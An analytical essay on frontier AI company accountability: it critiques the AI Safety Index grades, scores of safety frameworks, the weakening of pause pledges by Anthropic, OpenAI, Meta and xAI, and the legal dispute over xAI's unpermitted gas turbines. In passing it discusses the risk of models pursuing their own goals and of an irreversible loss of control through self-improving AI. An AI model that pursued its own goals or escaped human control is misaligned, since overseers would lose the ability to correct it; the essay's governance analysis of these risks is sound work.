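Someone who finds existential safety too speculative might leave it out, which would raise Anthropic's score to at least 2.85, a B-. Leaving out current harms instead would put xAI roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba, and might raise its grade from an F to a D-.

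But no choice of weights could bring another company into the top three, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than the other six companies in every domain. The reviewers' grades are therefore much stronger evidence of a gap between these three and the rest than of the order lower down, where Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.01.

### What outsiders cannot check

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot assess what a company spends on protecting its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose this. Because it relies on documents, it may undervalue a good safety culture. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company that convincingly described tests it never ran would get credit for them.

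Expert panels give little credit to a careful company that publishes nothing. DeepSeek's documentation for its V4 model mentions no tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek may have run no such tests, or may have run them privately. Its F for risk assessment would be the same either way, even though DeepSeek would have failed to test only in the first case.

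Publishing no test results is still evidence of carelessness. Suppose that nine in ten careless developers publish no results, compared with three in ten careful ones. Careless developers are then three times as likely as careful ones to publish nothing, a ratio that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. An observer who started at even odds should now think it 75 per cent likely that a developer with no published results is careless.

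The figure should be lower for Chinese companies. China has no binding national rules on assessing frontier risks, and the institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them. If six in ten careful Chinese developers also published nothing, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 and the probability of carelessness 60 per cent. For this reason, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, but let them decide how much allowance to make.

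Refusing the survey can hurt a company's grade in two ways. The company loses the chance to fill gaps in the public evidence, and answering the survey is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators. xAI has answered before but did not this time.

Publishing less can also help a company's grade. If a company says nothing about whether customers can retrain its best model, the institute assumes that they cannot. This favours the company, because retraining can remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their safety tests only after its staff were already using the model widely, and the reviewers criticised it for this. They did not make the same criticism of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which gave no timeline. The institute still ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment.

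Some conduct falls outside the indicators. The institute lists environmental costs among the harms that its benchmarks miss, so xAI's failing grade does not account for its gas turbines. For Anthropic, the reviewers looked at tests of Claude Opus 4.7, although the company had a more capable model, Mythos. The early June cut-off also excludes later events, such as Anthropic's September promise on access for outside evaluators.

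Even the numerical evidence has problems. On AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies, the institute lists an average of 0.77 for Google's Gemini. But Gemini's scores in the four categories range from 0.81 to 0.85, so their average can't be below 0.81. Meta's new model, Muse Spark, has no results on any of the four benchmark sets. The institute does not explain how reviewers handled the missing results, so Meta's D- for current harms is probably based more on its record, including a $375 million penalty in a case about children's safety.

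### Indicators that reward agreement with the institute

One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025. This open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed it, but none of their leaders have. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only head of a graded company who has signed.

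The Future of Life Institute argues that a signature matters because it publicly commits the signatory to restraint and strengthens precautionary norms. But a leader who believes that having a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer would find it hard to sign without contradicting that belief. The indicator measures companies against a standard of not building at all, so a refusal to sign doesn't show that a company builds carelessly.

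The indicator on public policy raises a similar problem. To earn an A for information sharing, a company must advocate stronger safety and accountability standards, including in legislation. The institute reasons that developers have the expertise and credibility to advise governments on sensible protections. Reviewers found Anthropic's policy engagement generally positive; the company had endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to be more open about safety. The reviewers found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to regulation.

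Lobbying is relevant to whether a company is irresponsible, since a company that blocks a sensible rule removes a check on itself and its rivals. But a responsible company may also oppose a badly written bill. Anthropic objected to parts of California's SB 1047 before its chief executive cautiously supported it. A reviewer who marks a company down for opposing a bill is therefore also judging whether the bill was a good one.

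A third indicator is whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, often dismisses such warnings as "distraction tactics". This is a serious failing if the risks are real, because a company is unlikely to guard against a danger it does not believe in, but if Mensch is right, Mistral loses marks for an accurate view. Acknowledging the risks is also not enough if a company does not act on them. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

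These indicators have a limited effect on the final score. If reviewers weighted the information-sharing indicators evenly, moving from an F to an A on the superintelligence statement would add 4 × 1/60, or about 0.07 points. That is enough to account for Z.ai's lead over Alibaba and would have lifted xAI to a D-, but it is far too small to account for Anthropic's two-point lead over xAI.

The existential safety domain has a larger effect, since it makes up a sixth of the overall score. The institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, and justifies including the domain by citing prominent researchers who consider such planning urgent. Someone who doubts that AI could threaten human survival will think the companies' overall scores are too low.

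The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but some have public positions on the matters they grade. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, he calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. Krueger and Revanur already held strong views about the industry when they graded it. They may well be right, and a panel of people who thought the risks trivial would have a bias of its own.

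### Four editions since 2024

For the first edition, in November 2024, a panel of seven graded six companies in six domains. Two more editions followed in July and December 2025. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and keeps 35 indicators from the December edition, so the last two editions are the easiest to compare.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
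| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework and more of its test results. In the same framework, Meta dropped its only firm promise to halt development, so a company can earn a higher grade for better documentation even while weakening a commitment.

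xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and at least three things changed for it at once. The wave of sexualised images from Grok came after the December edition. xAI stopped answering the survey. The institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, both in the current harms domain that xAI failed. The first change is a matter of xAI's conduct and the second of its openness, while the third is a change in the test. To separate them, the institute would have to regrade the December evidence with the new indicators included.

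OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means even less by itself, because the company missed a C+ by only 0.02. One new reviewer, Trager, joined the panel between the two editions, and a slightly stricter or more lenient reviewer could change a score by that much.

### When a low grade supports the charge

A single overall grade mixes several standards of care. The reviewers' material lets them compare a company's practices with legal requirements in Europe and the United States, with its peers' practices, and with its own promises. One indicator applies the standard of not building superintelligence at all. Citing xAI's F therefore doesn't explain which standard xAI fell below. The domain grades and the findings behind them are more useful.

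An F for safety frameworks means that a company has no credible framework. Mistral got an F after signing an international pledge at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and then not publishing one. The grade is good evidence that Mistral broke a promise, but weaker evidence about how it tests its models. An F for current harms is more serious. It means widespread failures and serious harms left uncontrolled, so it reflects what happened to people as well as what the company wrote down.

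A company can also behave badly despite having good written policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers lowered Meta's grade for this conduct, which would not have shown up in a simple checklist of policies.

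The Future of Life Institute presents its recommendations as ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Several of them involve publishing something, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. A company that already had good practices could raise its grade this way without becoming any safer, so a better grade may only reflect better documentation. Publication is still worthwhile because it gives outsiders a promise to check.

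The reviewers' detailed findings on xAI are stronger evidence of negligence than its overall score. They found no tests of whether its models could speed up AI research, and no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about release. xAI pays outsiders to report ordinary security flaws but excludes dangerous behaviour by its models from the scheme. Its leading rivals, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all pay for reports of at least some dangerous model behaviour. xAI could answer that it has private safeguards, but it would then have to explain why it left the survey blank.

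The charge of recklessness fits the highest-scoring companies better. Anthropic and OpenAI earned their scores partly by publishing their tests for dangerous abilities, which also show that they know about the risks. Several reviewers described both as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". If that judgement is right, the company with the best grade is knowingly taking a grave risk without adequate safeguards, and a critic would only have to show that the risk is unjustified to prove recklessness.

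## Safety policies and withdrawn pledges

A developer that knows about a grave risk can still argue that it has a plan for keeping the risk acceptable, usually set out in a safety framework. Anthropic published the first of these, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks are useful to critics because a company can hardly complain that its own standard is unfair, although it can also rewrite that standard.

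### What a framework should contain

SaferAI, the nonprofit whose ratings feed into the AI Safety Index, has studied these documents in the most detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, look for the following:

- Risk identification, which means listing the known dangers, searching for unknown ones, and working out how each could lead to harm.
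- A risk tolerance, the most risk the company is willing to accept. It could be a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, with a probability attached.
- If-then thresholds. If a model reaches a measurable level of danger, the company must have safeguards of a measurable strength, and must pause if it does not.
- Mitigations, such as security against theft of the model, filters against misuse, and evidence that the model itself will not try to cause harm.
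- Governance, meaning named people who decide, others who check them, and someone with the power to stop.

These parts depend on one another. In a hypothetical example, a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a chemical attack. It expects 10,000 dangerous requests a year, and estimates that each one the model answers has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack. Without safeguards the yearly risk is about 1 in 100, so the developer's filters must block at least 99 per cent of the requests. If they block only 95 per cent, the risk is five times the tolerance and the developer has to delay the release. Without a stated tolerance, nobody could tell whether 95 per cent was good enough, and the developer would be deciding how much risk the public bears by choosing its filters.

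### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each criterion they gave one of seven marks, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary treatment. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups that count equally. These are some of the results:

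| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Mitigations | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
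| Best practice of every peer combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

Meta scored 41 per cent for risk modelling, the best result of the twelve companies. Since 41 is not one of the seven marks, it must be an average over several narrower items. In its framework, Meta promises "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios" for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and says it maps the chains of events that could lead there. It also publishes examples, including an AI that breaks into a large company's well-defended network from start to finish without help. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for this. But Meta does not publish how likely or how severe each scenario is, and no company scored above 10 per cent for promising to update its scenarios with what its testers discover.

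Anthropic scored only 34 per cent, but the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. The 51 per cent figure is more damaging to the companies, because a company could reach it just by adopting promises that at least one competitor has already made. Under Hand's formula, a developer that omits a precaution can argue that the burden was too heavy, but that argument is much weaker when a rival has already adopted the precaution.

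The argument is strongest for governance, where a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75 per cent and the median score is 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documents anything like an executive risk officer. For risk analysis, OpenAI's 28 per cent already equals the score for combined best practice, so it could gain almost nothing by copying its peers. A low score in risk analysis is therefore better evidence of a weakness across the industry than of any one company's carelessness.

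Naming an officer does not settle who can stop a release. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the final decision jointly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions.

The study scores what companies promise rather than what they do, which is its main limit. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Yet that framework scores the same as Google DeepMind's on risk identification and risk analysis. A careful company with a thin document would score badly, as it would on the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues reasonably reply that their criteria cover things companies ought to publish, but this means a low score is direct evidence only of a poor document,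 and the company's conduct has to be inferred. They also check whether a promised process exists but not whether it is any good, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set far too high.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company that came third with 24 per cent. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score so that readers can check it.

### Four weakened pledges

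The pause pledge is the most demanding promise in a framework. It commits a developer to stop training or releasing a model if the model reaches a stated danger level without adequate safeguards. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the AI Safety Index's reviewers described four developers' retreat from their pledges as "moving the goalposts".

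Meta gave up its only firm promise to halt development. The evidence about Google DeepMind is weaker. Axios reports the reviewers' conclusion but does not compare the old and new wording, so the size of the change is unclear. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind relies on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", but the vagueness of its current policy does not show that the earlier one was firm.

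OpenAI's December 2023 framework limited both the release and the development of models based on their level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI said then that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

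OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus with stronger requirements, which is partly fair. OpenAI still promised not to deploy a model with High capabilities until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and to have safeguards during development for a model with Critical ones. Someone could read this as much the same promise with new labels. The exception for when a rival releases a dangerous model is harder to defend. It rests on the idea that a second dangerous model adds little to the danger of the first, which may sometimes be true. But if every developer adopted the exception, the least careful company could free all the others from their promises by releasing one model.

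### Anthropic's old and new wording

Anthropic's retreat drew the most attention because its pledge had been the best known. In a 2023 passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that its system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety procedures fell behind. Each level was a set of safeguards, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-3 includes filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security against thieves who do not work for a state.

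Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise to pause. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the policy | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards | "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" |
| Safeguards not ready | "we will pause training until" ASL-3 security is in place | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures that it does not yet match |
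| Security against hostile states | Required once AI can dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No threshold at this level |
| Announcing changes | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

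The old promise was weaker than its reputation. If ASL-3 safeguards were late, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster substitutes that gave the same assurance. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this exception covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023 and that Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

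Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. The existing ASL-3 protections stay in place.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. By version 3.4, dated 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also said the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its specific commitments do not cover. Neither addition restores the old pledge, because any company is free to pause, and one that considers pausing and decides against it has broken no promise.

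### The company's reasons and the replies

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

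Ambiguous tests make it harder to persuade governments and rivals to act, but they do not prevent a company from keeping its own promise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic also argues that it could not meet the higher requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strictest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible". A critic can reply that a pause pledge exists for exactly this situation, when a model is ready before its safeguards are. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, more or less accepts this in his personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He sees no plausible way to meet the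 higher standards in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thinks either would be a mistake for Anthropic unless the rest of the industry did the same.

The main reason is competition. Anthropic says that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the defence that a careful developer is better than a careless one, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses here. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but reply that a company which believes only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation. (Amodei did propose legislation later in the year.) They add that Anthropic could have kept more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval for releasing very capable models.

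Karnofsky's best argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a strong reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have forced the company to stop or to attempt something close to impossible. That incentive could distort the measurements the policy relied on. He also thinks that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can divert safety staff from more useful work, although he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons.

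Removing the consequence relieves the pressure on the measurement, but so would letting outsiders make the measurement. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report both covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In all other cases, as Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

They still came to prefer the new policy, because they thought it was better to admit that the company would not follow a promise in practice than to keep that promise on paper. That reasoning is persuasive about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, but it does not excuse the impression the company had given before then. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast.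 Karnofsky concedes that the impression was easy to get and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. Given the escape clause, it is probably more accurate to say that Anthropic let people rely on a stronger promise than the one it had written.

### Telling honest revision from retreat

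A responsible company sometimes has to change its safety policy, for example because a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing or a better safeguard becomes available. How much notice the company gave, whether its reasons are sound, what replaced the old promise, and how close its models were to the threshold at the time all help show whether it is applying what it has learned or trying to escape a commitment.

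Anthropic did poorly on notice because it published version 3.0 on the day the policy took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object first. Karnofsky, the principal adviser on the earlier policy, says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. For most of that time, the published policy still contained the words "we will pause training." Anthropic does at least keep its old versions online with a log of changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such logs and explanations, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened promise.

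Anthropic's reasons are detailed and mostly credible, but not all were new. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. In 2023 he helped METR, an AI safety nonprofit, develop the idea of these policies, and METR's first essay on them discussed what to do if cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. Anthropic could only have learned about the trouble with ambiguous tests by trying. But competition from careless rivals was foreseeable from the start, and a company that foresees a reason for breaking a promise should say so prominently when it makes the promise.

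Under the replacement policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its view of the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. If it justifies continuing partly by citing the risks from other developers, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that oversees its mission) must approve the report. The public learns more from these measures than it did from the old policy, but none of them automatically stops a dangerous model. Anthropic could rate the risk as high in a report and continue anyway. That would be unusually honest, but it would also help a critic argue that the company was reckless.

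Anthropic may have had to provide part of the replacement anyway. Williams and Freund note that the content of the Risk Reports resembles what laws in California and Europe already expect from companies. Later versions of the policy have tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review. In July, it narrowed its promise to share the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

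The timing of a change is the most revealing test, because a company has the strongest motive to weaken a rule just before the rule starts to constrain it. Anthropic says that it acted before reaching the higher levels. But Anthropic (2026) also writes in its history of the policy that, on 10 February 2026, it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic removed that threshold two weeks later.

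This was less serious than it looks. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security that the threshold required. The company would also have had to publish an argument that it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but it had just published a report on much the same subject. The thresholds that might have forced a pause were further away, though Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years.

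Two smaller revisions deserve the same scrutiny. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to no longer cover theft by its own staff with access to the model weights. It argued that such theft had little bearing on the dangers in question. In July 2026, it decided that AI doing much of the research would not cross its main research threshold if overall progress stayed steady. That threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If Amodei was right that progress sped up drastically from about that summer, the revision gives Anthropic no obvious grounds for saying the threshold had not been crossed.

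xAI offers a clearer case of bad timing. Its draft framework contained specific danger thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without them, as Stelling and colleagues recount.

In August 2026, OpenAI too was rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had already judged that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" risk of cyberattacks. The timing was suspicious, but OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and announced extra safeguards that would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training. Rewriting a framework at this point is a retreat only if the new rules are less strict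 than the old ones.

### When the law enforces a company's own promises

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only by their own staff. A developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

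When xAI released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised, critics could accuse it of breaking its word. Under SB 53, a similar failure by a company covered by the law might now also be illegal.

But California's approach gives developers a reason to make vaguer commitments. Suppose two developers both release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. One had promised in its framework to pause in such a case, and the other had written that it "may consider" pausing. Only the first has clearly violated its framework, although both exposed the public to the same danger. Company lawyers will foresee this and advise vaguer wording. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create legal liability, but reply that frameworks are meant to provide accountability. That is a good reason for the public to want detailed commitments, but it doesn't give companies an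 incentive to make them.

The fine is also too small to enforce an expensive promise. If a month's pause would cost a developer $300 million, a $1 million penalty will hardly affect its decision whether to pause. The penalty may still affect how the developer drafts its policy, because removing a firm promise costs almost nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a document for their legal duties, separate from their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, two months before it dropped the pause pledge from its voluntary policy. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the risks that the Californian and European laws define. OpenAI (2026) explains that practices that go beyond the law remain in its Preparedness Framework. There are innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since a regulator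 needs one that matches the statute, but the separation could leave a company's most ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce. An observer who wants to know whether a promise has legal force should check which document contains it.

Lawmakers can reduce the reward for vagueness by specifying what a framework must contain, as the European Code does to some extent. A company that must state a risk tolerance cannot escape liability by leaving it out. Independent audits would also help. Stelling and colleagues give companies credit for audits on some criteria because an auditor can verify what a company does even when its public promises are vague. An auditor could also have told the public whether xAI had run the tests whose results were missing.

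## xAI's gas turbines and the missing air permits

No court has decided whether xAI was allowed to run the gas turbines it started using in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, even though it should be easier to show that a developer broke a pollution law than that it broke its own safety framework. Air pollution law has most of what AI safety law lacks, including numerical limits, permits that a company must get before it builds, daily fines, and a right for neighbours to sue.

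### From Memphis to Southaven

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent xAI's opponents, has published a timeline of the dispute, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Its wording is partisan, but most entries concern letters, permits and photographs that others can check. xAI started installing turbines at its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, soon after the project became public in June 2024. When SELC asked the county health department for the site's permits that August, the department had none.

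In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 9 April, while the application was pending, SELC photographed 35 turbines from the air. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. SELC returned two weeks later with thermal imaging, which showed more than 30 in operation.

In June, SELC warned xAI that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. xAI then removed the turbines that its application did not cover, and the county approved the other 15 on 2 July. The county also considered "temporary" turbines exempt from permits. SELC appealed, but the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December, so nobody ruled on whether the extra turbines had been legal. Removing them was not an admission of guilt, because a company may do so just to avoid a lawsuit. But after SELC's warning, xAI knew that its opponents were ready to sue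 over turbines without permits.

Two weeks after the county's approval, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from the company's second data centre, Colossus 2. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* explains that the grid could not supply enough electricity on xAI's schedule, so the company brought in portable turbines. It also reports that US Senator Sheldon Whitehouse quoted an xAI manager describing the plan as copying and pasting from Colossus 1.

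The number of temporary turbines at Southaven grew quickly:

| Date | Turbines | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 27 | xAI |
| April 2026 | 33 | The NAACP |
| May 2026 | 46 | State regulators |
| June 2026 | 60 | State regulators |
| July 2026 | 69 | State regulators |

Other counts differ slightly. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its figure from regulators' emails. The evidence does not support the headline's suggestion that xAI lied about the number. Scientific American reports that xAI added 42 of the 69 turbines in 2026, which leaves 27 from the year before, the number xAI gave in January. A fairer complaint is that xAI more than doubled the number of turbines after giving that figure, and the public learned of the increase from state records.

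### "Mobile" and "temporary"

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large "stationary source" of pollution. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the rules that it says apply. Southaven's county officially meets federal air standards, and in such places the duty begins when a plant could emit 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. To get a permit, the company must:

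- show by modelling that the plant will not push the air past federal limits;
- fit the best available pollution controls;
- give the public a chance to comment.

xAI's turbines sit on trailers. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that they would need no permits, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The regulator called them mobile because of the trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

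The NAACP replies that a federal emission standard classes a turbine as stationary if it does not move while running, even when it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". These turbines run only when parked. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) describes a court filing in which the NAACP alleges that each turbine is more than 100 feet long and weighs 200,000 pounds.

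"Temporary" is harder to define because the 12-month limit could apply to each turbine or to the whole plant. If it applies to each turbine, a company could run a plant indefinitely by replacing the turbines every eleven months. The Southaven plant started up in the second half of 2025, and under its present timetable the last temporary turbine could stay until July 2027. By then, the plant would have run for nearly two years on turbines that may each count as temporary.

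Whether the law counts each turbine separately or the plant as a whole also matters for the 250-ton threshold. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 63 tons each. One turbine would be far below the threshold, four would slightly exceed it, and all 27 would exceed it almost sevenfold. If the law treats the plant as one stationary source, it would need a permit even if the NAACP's estimate were six times too high.

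In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) addressed portable turbines while revising its emission standards. According to SELC, the EPA stated that even temporary turbines require permits, but Scientific American reports only that temporary turbines above federal emission thresholds may still require them. Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, presented images of the site in February as proof that xAI was defying the EPA. "Defying" is too strong if the EPA said only that permits may be necessary. Under either account, xAI could no longer assume that putting turbines on trailers and keeping within a 12-month limit exempted them from permits.

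xAI did apply for a permit in January, but for a different set of machines: 41 permanent turbines on the same site. More than 300 people came to the public hearing in February, and every speaker opposed the plan. Mississippi approved it on 10 March, and SELC has appealed. The permit does not cover the temporary turbines, which supplied the data centre while xAI built the permanent plant.

By late July, the first temporary turbines were about to reach their 12-month limit and the permanent plant was late. The state had said it would consider enforcement if any turbine ran past the limit. Instead, on 30 July, it signed an agreement that lets 13 of them run until the end of 2026 and sets dates for retiring the others. *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that xAI presented this as a rapid removal. The agreement gives the state enforceable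 dates, but it also extended the 12-month limit, which had been the state's reason for not requiring permits.

### What the court has decided

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. The NAACP wants the court to fine the companies and to stop the turbines until they have permits and pollution controls. On 6 May, it also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

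On 15 June, the Justice Department filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the case as a plaintiff and then have it dismissed for good. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, notes that the government did not want to argue about permits. The United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to demand its dismissal, according to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*.

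The government gave two main reasons. It argued that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, which had chosen not to act against xAI, and that the data centre was vital to national security. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the war with Iran.

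The Pentagon may well be right that it needs Grok, although it is also an xAI customer with a contract worth up to $200 million. That need bears more on the remedy than on whether xAI needs a permit, since a judge deciding on an injunction has to consider how a shutdown would affect the public. The military's reliance on Grok also doesn't explain why xAI installed these turbines without first seeking permits. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI* calls the security argument a cover for protecting wealthy companies. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP alongside SELC, offers no proof of that motive.

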